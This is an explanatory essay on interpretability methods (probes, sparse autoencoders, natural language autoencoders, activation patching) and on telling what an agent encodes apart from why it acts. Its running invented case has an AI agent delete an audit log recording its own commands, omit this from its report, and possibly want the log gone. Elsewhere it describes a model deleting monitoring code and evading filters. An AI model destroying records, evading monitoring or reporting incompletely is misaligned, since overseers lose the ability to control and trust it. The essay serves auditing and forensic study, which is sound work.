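# What an AI model represents and why it chose an action: two kinds of explanation

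## Two questions about an agent's action

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Interpretability researchers can offer two kinds of finding about a network's action. A representation-level finding shows that the network's internal state carried certain information at the time, for example that a particular file was an audit log. A causal account of the decision explains what would have had to be different for the network to act differently. People easily confuse the two, because "the model knew it was an audit log" sounds like the start of an explanation of why the model deleted it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image-recognition networks that count objects, distinguishes the question of what information is present from the question of what information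 is used.

The distinction matters more in practice now that language models run commands, edit files and send messages with little supervision. When one does damage, somebody has to carry out an audit, an investigation of what the agent did and why, so that someone can decide what to do about it.

### How a language-model agent comes to act

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Software splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives an example sentence in which "beautiful" is one token and the city name "Leiden" is two. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Because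 the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs.

Between input and output there are only numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post by the company that makes the Claude models, has a plain description of the process: words go in, the model works on long lists of numbers, and words come out. Each such list is an activation, the vector that the network computes at a given layer and token position. A layer is one stage of processing, and large models stack dozens of them. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Van Duijn and colleagues write the rule as

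h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is the computation that the layer performs. (F_ℓ also draws on the vectors at earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out.) The last vector is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers have added along the way. Information that an early layer writes into the vector can persist through many later ones, and nothing in the rule obliges any later layer to read it. An outside observer may be able to find it there all the same.

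A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model plus a harness, the program that builds the prompt, reads the model's output and carries out any tool calls in it. A tool call is text in an agreed format that requests an action, such as running a shell command. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, says that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and that the prompt grows with the conversation. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. The model continues from this text, so it can influence what follows, but it may not accurately describe the computation that produced the action.

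An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of observations, reasoning, tool calls and results in one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end of the run. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The guide also treats an evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the harness and the model together. An auditor has reason to examine both too, because a bad action may have happened because the harness cut a sentence from the operator's instructions to save room, so the model never received it. The trajectory normally contains text but no activations. To obtain activations, an investigator with access to the model's weights has to run the recorded text through the model again.

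### An invented case: the deleted audit log

An invented case helps distinguish the two kinds of explanation. A company runs an agent on a server whose disk is nearly full, and an operator tells the agent to free up space so that the night's backup can run. The agent lists the files, reads the first few lines of several, writes in its chain of thought that it will remove large files that no running program needs, and deletes six. The largest, at 40 gigabytes, is an audit log that records every command people and agents have run on the server, including this agent's own. In its final message, the agent reports how much space it freed but doesn't mention the log.

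An investigator then applies a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. This probe distinguishes audit logs from other files, and it classifies the file as an audit log with high confidence from the activation just before the delete command. If the probe is right, the information was decodable, meaning that a separately trained classifier could recover it from the activations, whether or not the model used it. At least four explanations of the deletion are still possible.

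| Explanation | Part played by "this file is an audit log" | A change that would have spared the log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the instruction as permission to remove anything not in use | Encoded, but no bar to deletion under that reading | The operator adds "keep all logs" |
| The agent ranked the files by size and worked down from the top | Encoded and unused | The log is small |
| The agent took the log to be expendable | Used, as grounds for thinking the deletion harmless | A note in the directory marks the log as the only copy |
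| The agent wanted the log gone | Used, as the reason for the deletion | The log contains nothing about the agent |

The probe reading is identical in all four rows. The explanations differ in the last column, where every entry states what would have happened under other conditions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on model forensics (the investigation of why a model took a worrying action), describes this difficulty with the phrase "Behavior underdetermines motivation". The investigator in the invented case has also looked inside the model, but the difficulty remains because all four explanations are consistent with the internal measurement.

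*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such failures into three general kinds. An agent may represent its situation wrongly, favour a bad outcome, or have the relevant information available without that information determining what it does. Misreading the instruction and wrongly supposing that a copy exists are errors of belief, while wanting the log gone is a matter of preference. Ranking by size is a failure of the third kind. Okcu and colleagues point out that these failures can look alike from outside but call for different explanations and interventions. They can also occur together. An agent could start from the largest file and also treat logs as disposable, in which case it might take two changes to save the log.

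### Four claims of rising strength

If an investigator cites the probe reading to show that the agent "deleted the file because it was an audit log", they could be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The information is encoded. Evidence: a separately trained reader recovers it from the activations, on cases outside the reader's training data.
2. The model uses it. Evidence: removing or altering it inside the model changes later computation or behaviour in the predicted way.
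3. It made the difference to this action. Evidence: the same run, with that information alone changed, no longer leads to the deletion.
4. It reflects a motive that would show up elsewhere. Evidence: predictions from the motive hold in new situations where the rival explanations predict something else.

The first three claims correspond roughly to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this hierarchy to language models, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example. Evidence that answers a question at one level does not support a claim at the level above. Let h be an activation at a given layer and y be whether the model refuses. The associational question is whether h helps to predict y, or p(y | h) ≠ p(y). A positive answer supports the claim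 that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. The interventional question is whether refusal changes when the experimenter sets the activation to a chosen value h̃ and lets the rest of the computation run, which is written p(y | do(h := h̃)). A positive answer supports a claim about the effect of that intervention under the tested conditions. The counterfactual question is which change to the activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it should have refused but complied with.

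The invented probe reading is weak evidence even by the standard of the bottom rung. It links the activations to a property of the file, but nobody has yet checked whether it predicts deletion.

The first claim does not establish the second, because a model may encode information that it never uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish all the information that an observer could decode from the part that later computation uses. Even a strong correlation between the encoding and the action would not show that one caused the other, because a third factor may cause both. Suppose the log is in a directory called "logs", and the model treats any file there as disposable. The directory name then helps the model to encode "audit log" and also leads it to delete the file, while the encoding contributes nothing to the deletion. To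 rule this out, an investigator needs an intervention, a deliberate change to a prompt, a transcript or an activation, made to see what changes downstream. Activation patching, for instance, replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another and measures the effect on the output.

The second claim is usually about averages, which may not explain the single event that an audit usually examines. A model might rely on file type in most clean-up tasks and still have chosen this file for its size. Investigators can rerun the same model on the same text with one thing changed, but because the model samples tokens randomly, the reruns only show how often the agent takes an action. If the agent deletes the log in 80 of 100 reruns, but deletes a video cache of equal size in only 15 of 100, then the file's type greatly affected the chance of deletion. The investigator can conclude that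 it probably mattered in the single run that destroyed the log. Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic, and hold that counterfactual claims about a particular prompt remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

Even a clean, successful intervention is not enough to establish the fourth claim. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, since the same effect of an intervention may fit several accounts of what the altered component does. We would expect erasing "audit log" from the activations to stop the deletion both if the agent thought logs were expendable and if it wanted this particular log gone. Some causes are also not motives. *Why did my model do that*, a set of case studies in model forensics, separates motivating factors, which give a model a reason to act, from enabling factors, which make it conclude that it should act on that reason and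 not defer to someone else. In the invented case, the absence of any human reviewer might be an enabling factor. Adding a reviewer would then stop the deletion, but the lack of one would not be the agent's reason for deleting the log.

A motive, in the sense that *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives to "motivation", is a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. Saying that a model "wanted the log gone" is shorthand for such a factor and doesn't imply that the model experiences anything. Researchers can test for a motive by observing the agent in other situations. An agent with a disposition to escape oversight should delete small audit logs as well as large ones, look for another route when the system blocks the delete command, and tamper with records in tasks unrelated to disk space. An agent that ranks files by size should do none of this.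 There may also be no simple factor. The same post, in a passage credited mostly to the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey, describes a possible model in which one circuit drives a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of it. For such a model, the third claim could be true of a particular action even though there was no simple factor for the fourth to refer to.

### Why the remedy depends on the explanation

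The post gives an example similar to the invented one, in which an AI company catches its model deleting code that monitors the model's actions. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should prevent a repetition. If the model meant to subvert the monitoring, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion from simulated deployments: a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead. To tell which kind they have, they look at what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning (which they treat with caution), and how its behaviour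 changed across nearby runs and altered versions of the scenario.

In the audit-log case, a clearer instruction would prevent the misreading, and a written retention policy would correct the belief that logs are expendable. A list of protected files would stop an agent that chooses files by size. None of these would help much against an agent that wants the log gone, because it could overwrite the file, or switch off the logging service without touching the file. To guard against that agent, the company would have to keep a copy of the log on a machine the agent cannot reach, cut the agent's permissions, and perhaps withdraw the model.

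A prudent company should keep the copy whatever the explanation, and for this one log the cause may hardly matter. But the company has presumably given the same model other work, and the right treatment of that work depends on whether the deletion came from an ambiguous sentence or from a disposition that the model has in every task. The deletion alone can't settle this. *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the premise that worrying behaviour is not enough to establish misalignment, since confusion can produce it too. The invented probe detects only that the agent encoded what kind of file it was deleting. That reading can look like evidence of misalignment, because the usual test is whether the system knew it was violating the user's intent, but encoding the kind of file is different from encoding that the operator would object.

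A company that mistakes subversion for confusion installs a filter and leaves a hostile agent running behind it. The opposite mistake leads to heavy restrictions that were not needed. If the company also publicises the case, it may do further harm, because repeated sensational reports about AI behaviour make a later, genuine case harder to believe.

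## What it takes to show that a model represents something

The weakest claim about the deleted audit log was that the agent's activations encoded what kind of file it was. Even this claim needs more support than a single high-confidence probe reading.

### Building a probe for audit logs

To build a probe, an investigator collects many activations and labels each one, with y = 1 if the property is present and y = 0 if it is absent. They fit a classifier to most of these pairs and score it on the rest, the held-out data. The language model itself does not change. A common choice is the linear probe,

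p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights, b is an offset and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the probabilities agree with the labels as closely as possible. Some researchers instead use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can pick up more complicated patterns.

Suppose the investigator gathers 2,000 files from other servers, half of them audit logs, has the agent read each one, and records the activation just before it acts on the file. They fit a linear probe to 1,600 of these activations and test it on the other 400. It gets 376 right, or 94%, where guessing would get about half. But administrators tend to give audit logs names like "audit.log", and a classifier that receives only the file name gets 364 right. The 12-file difference could be chance. The investigator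 adds a harder test with 200 files whose names mislead, such as an audit log called "cache_old.bin" or a video cache called "audit.log".

| Classifier (invented figures) | 400 ordinary files | 200 files with misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| File name only | 91% | 12% |
| Probe on activations | 94% | 81% |
| File name and first lines of the file | 95% | 83% |

On the files with misleading names, the name-only classifier does far worse than guessing while the probe still does well, so the activations must contain some information about the files' contents. But a classifier that reads the first lines of each file does just as well as the probe. The investigator has shown that the kind of file could be decoded from the activations at that point, but has no evidence that the model worked out anything beyond what was obvious from the text.

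The labels are also a problem because they record what each file was, not what the agent took it for. If the agent mistakes a video cache for an audit log and the probe outputs "audit log", the scoring counts this as an error, even though the probe may have read the activation correctly.

### Why a high score can mislead

A powerful probe may learn a task from its training data instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with part-of-speech probes fitted to activations from ELMo, an early language model. They built a control task by randomly assigning each distinct word one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe can only succeed by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its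 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. An MLP probe and a linear probe did almost equally well on the real task, at 97.3% and 97.2%, but the MLP memorised far more of the control tags, scoring 92.8% against 71.2%. The MLP's selectivity was therefore 4.5 points and the linear probe's was 26. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

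The investigator in the audit-log case could give each directory a random label and fit the same kind of probe to those labels. If the new probe scored 70%, the real probe would have a selectivity of 24 points, but if it scored 93%, the original result could come from recognising directories.

The control has to match the shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought will work when patched into another run. Activations from early positions work more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat the shuffled control.

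*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes selectivity by questioning the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone. If it were, the probe should do equally well whatever representations it received. The paper reports a probing method that scored 74.5% on a random-tag control, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes only that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe relied on the property or on something spurious.

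Random labels don't help with correlated properties, like the file name in the invented case. Researchers need two other checks for these: baselines that read only the text, and test cases in which the correlation does not hold. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses both checks to test probes that predict what capabilities a user's query calls for. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, were right 79% of the time. Two text-only classifiers, one using short word sequences and the other sentence embeddings, were right about 62% of the time.

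Another approach is to hold the surface text constant when building the training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains deception probes on pairs in which the model's response is the same factual statement, but one system prompt asks for honesty and the other for dishonesty. The researchers also discard the activations at the last five tokens of the response, so that the probe cannot detect whether the statement turned out true. But the probe predicts which prompt the model received, and the prompt is part of the input, so a probe that detected only the instruction to be dishonest would do as well as one that detected an intention to deceive.

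Copying of this kind is common, because a transformer carries information from earlier tokens forward to later ones. It may still be useful to an auditor, since it can matter a great deal that a fact from the prompt was still available when the agent acted. But it isn't enough to show that the model inferred or believed the fact. To support that claim, the auditor needs cases where the prompt leaves the fact out, such as a log in a proprietary format that the model could recognise only from its training.

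### Sparse autoencoders and activation oracles

Probes test for properties that the investigator has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for properties nobody has named yet. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate code. In the sparse kind, the code has a very large number of entries, and a penalty during training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one input. The network rebuilds each activation as

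h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

where the d's are fixed directions learned in training and the f's are their strengths for this activation. Each direction, with its strength, is called a feature. Researchers use far more features than the activation has dimensions because they suspect that models pack many overlapping concepts into the same space.

Training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, so the features have no names. A person or another model reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and writes a label, such as "log files". Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that people usually check such a label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active, and that a label for something merely correlated with the feature can pass this test. Such a label may then fail on new data, so the file-name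 problem also arises in labelling.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to play Taboo, in which it must lead the user to a secret word without saying it. When asked about this model's activations, the oracle gives both the goal and the word, "tree". According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the usual training combines conversational questions and answers, yes-or-no classification tasks, and practice at predicting the text before or after a given activation.

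The same paper describes a confound called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and then answers from that text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much this matters. On six sets of factual questions used in earlier work, a Llama model trained to read activations averaged 64%, as did the same base model given the input text and no activations. They then trained a target model on invented biographies of people who do not exist. A reader that had not seen the biographies answered none of the questions about these people correctly from the target's activations. When the reader knew the biographies and the target did not, the reader used its own knowledge to give the correct answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Li and colleagues used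 models of about eight billion parameters, and larger readers may behave differently.

The question itself can also cause an oracle to give a wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewordings of a question changed their oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about choosing a memorable brand name.

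### How a natural language autoencoder works

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, produces a description without needing a question. It replaces the numerical code of an ordinary autoencoder with English text.

1. Researchers take an activation h from one layer of the target model, usually past the middle.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model with further training, receives h in the place where a word's vector would normally go. It writes a description z of four or five short passages.
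3. The reconstructor, another copy cut off after the chosen layer, receives only the text z and outputs a vector ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both models to make the average squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward the closer ĥ comes to h.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a system that always outputs the average activation. NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

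This objective doesn't require z to be readable or true. In early experiments that started from unmodified copies, some runs began producing garbled text even as the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude. Claude was instructed to summarize the text leading up to each activation by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this starting style. The descriptions sound like accounts of a model's thinking partly because the verbalizer was first trained to imitate such accounts.

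### Why a fluent description can be false

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. They imagine describing a state with a list of apologetic words that activate it, such as "sorry", and an explanation that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, a false account of the state's purpose would score as well as a true one, as long as the reconstructed vector ended up no further from the original.

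In the audit-log case, an NLA might describe the activation before the delete command as "server clean-up, large audit log, assistant removing evidence of its own commands". The investigator can check the clean-up and the log against the transcript. "Removing evidence" would matter most in an audit, but a good reconstruction score gives little reason to believe it over "removing a large file".

Even claims about the text are often false. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the source text. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. One source text gave a singer's stage name as Jonn Hart and his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description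 offered three other "real" names. Yet the descriptions were informative. Another model that read only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. (A claim can also be unsupported by the text and still be true of the model's processing, so these percentages are not simply rates of falsehood.)

It is unclear whether more training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial but stayed roughly flat over training, while Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and saw unsupported claims increase as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and judges. In principle, training with the reconstructor should reduce false claims, and deleting a true claim does hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too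 noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, altered claims one at a time in descriptions from a released NLA. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims detectably affected the reconstruction, which seems to depend mostly on the gist of the description. The figure is a lower bound because the test often misses information known to be present. In small synthetic experiments, Dingeto also found that verbalizers and reconstructors developed private codes, in which a false word reliably stood for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so codes in the exact wording are unlikely, although a consistent substitution of one concept for another might survive translation.

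Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The accuracy of checkable claims rose substantially, but when they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The judge can also assess only claims that someone can verify, and "removing evidence" would not be one of them.

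Bazzani and Mossing also provide some of the better evidence that NLAs do more than repeat the prompt. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The activations apparently encoded more than the model could report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so the clues must be in the text. A verbalizer can also, in principle, add inferences of its own.

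Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across descriptions and check them by other methods. To test whether NLAs detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being evaluated, they compared evaluations with real use, made test prompts more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from the suspicion. The NLA measure generally changed as predicted. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state encoding how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. This problem of correlated properties is harder to solve here because nobody can look up what the model believed.

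### Maps and plans in a grid-world agent

Most of the work above concerns text that a model reads, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that acts. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which moved through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares towards a goal. At every step, the prompt showed the whole grid, with one token per square, and the model reasoned briefly before choosing to go up, down, left or right.

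They decoded a map from activations on formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The probe received an activation and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the grid. Repeating this for every square gave a full map. An MLP probe was right for about 70% of squares, though it often missed walls. Its maps were blurry, with several squares near the true position marked as the agent or the goal, but its single best guess for each position was on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids.

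A linear probe reached only 39%, and Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. This inference is weak because a linear probe adds the contributions of the activation and the coordinates without allowing any interaction between them. One step to the right therefore changes the score for "goal" by the same amount on every grid, so the probe would reconstruct the grid poorly even if the model encoded positions linearly.

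They report no random-label or text-only control for the map probe, and 70% is hard to judge without one. The example grids in their prompts have a wall along the whole border. On an 11 × 11 grid, the border makes up 40 of the 121 squares, and a classifier given only the coordinates could get those right. The locations of the agent and the goal are better evidence because they vary from grid to grid. Both are in the prompt, so the probe shows that the model had gathered their rough positions at the end of the prompt, just before it started reasoning.

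Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the agent's moves fit the decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map, and 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but there are only four possible moves and often two of them are optimal, so a wrong move will quite often be right on a map with the goal shifted by a square or two. Maps with random errors of the same size would be a fair comparison. About 87% of the agent's moves were optimal on the real grid, slightly more than on the decoded map, and moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid. Many errors in the maps therefore probably came from the probe rather than the agent.

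A separate decoder tried to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the agent's reasoning and 66.5% using activations from after it, where random guessing would get 25%. For sequences of five moves, the activations from before the reasoning gave better results, with the whole sequence right 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% for random guessing. A larger decoder did not do consistently better, which suggests that the decoder was not solving the maze itself. But routes through a grid often repeat the same move, so random guessing is easy to beat. The improvement in predicting the next move after reasoning may also be a form of copying, because the model has usually chosen a move in its reasoning text by then.

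The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that, with reasoning, the model's activations encode less about the layout of the grid and more about the next action. It is still unclear whether the model uses the decoded map at all, because replacing activations at one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts.

### Is carrying information enough?

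Philosophers disagree about whether results like these show that the agent *represents* the grid. On one view, a state represents whatever it carries information about. This view fits the way researchers use probes, and it lets them measure representation without knowing how the rest of the network works. It also has practical appeal, because information that a model doesn't use in one task may affect its behavior in another.

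The difficulty is that information is cheap. If Y is a property of the input text X, and the model computes the activation H from X alone, then

I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I measures how much one quantity tells us about another. Computation can make information easier to extract, but it cannot add any. A text file containing the prompt therefore carries at least as much information about the grid as the activations do, and few people would say that the file represents where the goal is in the sense that matters for explaining an agent. Defenders of the view can require the information to be easy to extract, but then they have to say how powerful a probe may be, which is the problem that control tasks were meant to address.

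The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), held that a representation must have the function of indicating something. In a system that learns, an internal state acquires this function when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. The state can then misrepresent, as a fuel gauge does when it sticks at "full". Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), adapted similar ideas to language models and proposed three criteria for when a model's internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property.

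Suppose the agent's activations encode "audit log" when it reads the video cache called "audit.log", and the agent therefore handles the file as it handles real audit logs. Then it makes sense to say that the agent represented the file incorrectly. If the encoding had no effect on the agent's actions, there would be little reason to call it the agent's mistake rather than a misleading pattern in the numbers. The probe results don't show whether the blurry grid maps affect the agent's actions, so calling the maps the agent's "beliefs", as Arghal and colleagues do, goes further than those results.

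On Harding's criteria, "the model represented the file as an audit log" implies that the model both encodes the information and uses it. An investigator whose probe is 94% accurate has evidence for the information criterion, but still has to intervene on the activations to find out whether the model uses what the probe detects. If removing the information from one place doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still use it, since it may hold the same information elsewhere.

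## Activation patching: changing internal states to find causes

Activation patching, which swaps activations between runs, lets an investigator test whether the agent used the information that the file was an audit log.

### A swap between two runs

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) sets out the procedure in steps. Suppose the agent's next token must be either "delete" or "archive".

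1. The investigator writes two versions of the prompt that differ in one fact. In one, the largest file is an audit log. In the other, it is a video cache of the same size. Both have the same number of tokens, so that positions match.
2. The clean run uses the audit-log version, and the investigator saves its activations.
3. The contrasting run uses the video-cache version.
4. The investigator runs the video-cache version again but overwrites one activation, say the one at layer 20 and the last token of the prompt, with the activation from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual from the new vector.
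5. The investigator measures how far the output has moved towards that of the clean run, then repeats the swap at other layers and tokens.

The measurement uses logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference between the two actions is

LD = logit("delete") − logit("archive")

A positive value favours deletion. LD is also the natural logarithm of the odds, so a value of 3.0 means odds of about 20 to 1. The normalised recovery expresses the effect of the patch as a fraction of the gap between the two runs:

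recovery = (LD_patched − LD_contrast) / (LD_clean − LD_contrast)

| Run (invented figures) | Logit difference | Chance of "delete" rather than "archive" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: audit log | 3.0 | 95% |
| Contrast: video cache | −1.0 | 27% |
| Patched: video cache with one activation from the clean run | 2.0 | 88% |

Here the recovery is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75. A recovery of 1 means the patched run behaves like the clean one, and 0 means the patch had no effect. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that scores can fall outside this range.

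The same calculation with probabilities gives about 0.9, so the choice of measure matters. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), switching from logit difference to probability made one token of the prompt look considerably more important to a model's recall of facts. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because each part of a transformer adds to a running vector, which roughly amounts to adding to the logits. But adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

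A recovery of 0.75 means that, for this pair of prompts, some difference between the audit log and video cache activations is enough to move the model three quarters of the way from archiving to deleting. This doesn't show that layer 20 made 75% of the decision. The activation there already contains what earlier layers added, so several places can each recover 0.75. At the last layer and last token, the recovery is always 1, because the model computes the next token from that vector alone.

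The number also doesn't show which information caused the effect. If the audit log contains the agent's own commands and the cache does not, the patch carries that difference over too. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation locates where the model keeps track of the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. Patching can't reveal the effect of anything the two prompts share. Both versions of the agent's prompt mention the nearly full disk, so patching between them can't show that the disk is why the agent is deleting anything at all.

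A patch can raise the logit difference by damaging the model. If it only removed the preference for archiving, leaving the two actions with equal logits, LD would be 0 and the recovery 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logit of each answer separately. They also stress that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts that produced it.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

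The experiment above tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour. The reverse experiment puts the video-cache activation into the audit-log run. If deletion stops, the original activation was necessary for it, at least while everything else stayed the same. The two tests can disagree if, for example, one component of the model recognises the log by its file name, another recognises it by its first lines, and either is enough to cause deletion. Each component's activation would then be sufficient for deletion but not necessary.

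| What the model needs in order to delete | Restore one component in the video-cache run | Break one component in the audit-log run |
|---|---|---|
| Either component | It deletes | It still deletes |
| Both components | It still archives | It archives |

If either of two components is enough to produce the behavior, an investigator who only breaks them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. If the model needs both, an investigator who only restores them one at a time will make the same mistake.

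To break a behaviour without a second prompt, an investigator can use ablation, which overwrites an activation with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Ablation is cruder than patching because it removes everything the activation carries. If ablation stops the deletion, it may have removed the information that the file is an audit log, or the information about what the operator asked. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between matched prompts in most situations.

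Steering, a close relative of patching, adds a chosen direction to the activation instead of replacing it:

h̃ = h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Researchers often obtain v by averaging the difference between two groups of activations, such as those from audit-log prompts and those from video-cache prompts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put patching and steering on one scale. If a is the strength of some direction in the clean run and a′ its strength in the contrasting run, the experimenter sets it to

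a + k(a′ − a)

Setting k = 0 changes nothing, and k = 1 is an ordinary patch. Values above 1, like strong steering, push the model further than the contrasting prompt would. Strong steering may therefore show that a direction can change an action without showing that it ever does in ordinary use.

### How models decide to call a tool

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to a choice that every agent makes repeatedly, whether to call a tool or answer in text. They mainly studied Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. When this model calls a tool, the first token of its response is a special marker, so that token alone shows which option it chose.

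They wrote pairs of coding prompts that differed in a single verb. The model called its file-writing tool when asked to "save" a function in a file, but replied in text when asked to "explore" the function. They kept 500 pairs in which the verb made this difference, using 300 to develop the analysis and 200 to test it.

Patching activations from the "save" type of prompt into the "explore" type showed that the signal moves from the verb in early layers to the last token of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24 of 36, patching the last token produced a tool call on all the test prompts. Some late layer had to give this result, because patching the last token at the final layer always does. It is more informative that one fixed vector could replace the individual patches. Gong and colleagues averaged the difference between the two activations over the 300 pairs to get a "tool-call vector".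 Adding it to the activation on test prompts that had led to text produced a call every time, and subtracting it on prompts that had led to a call always prevented one.

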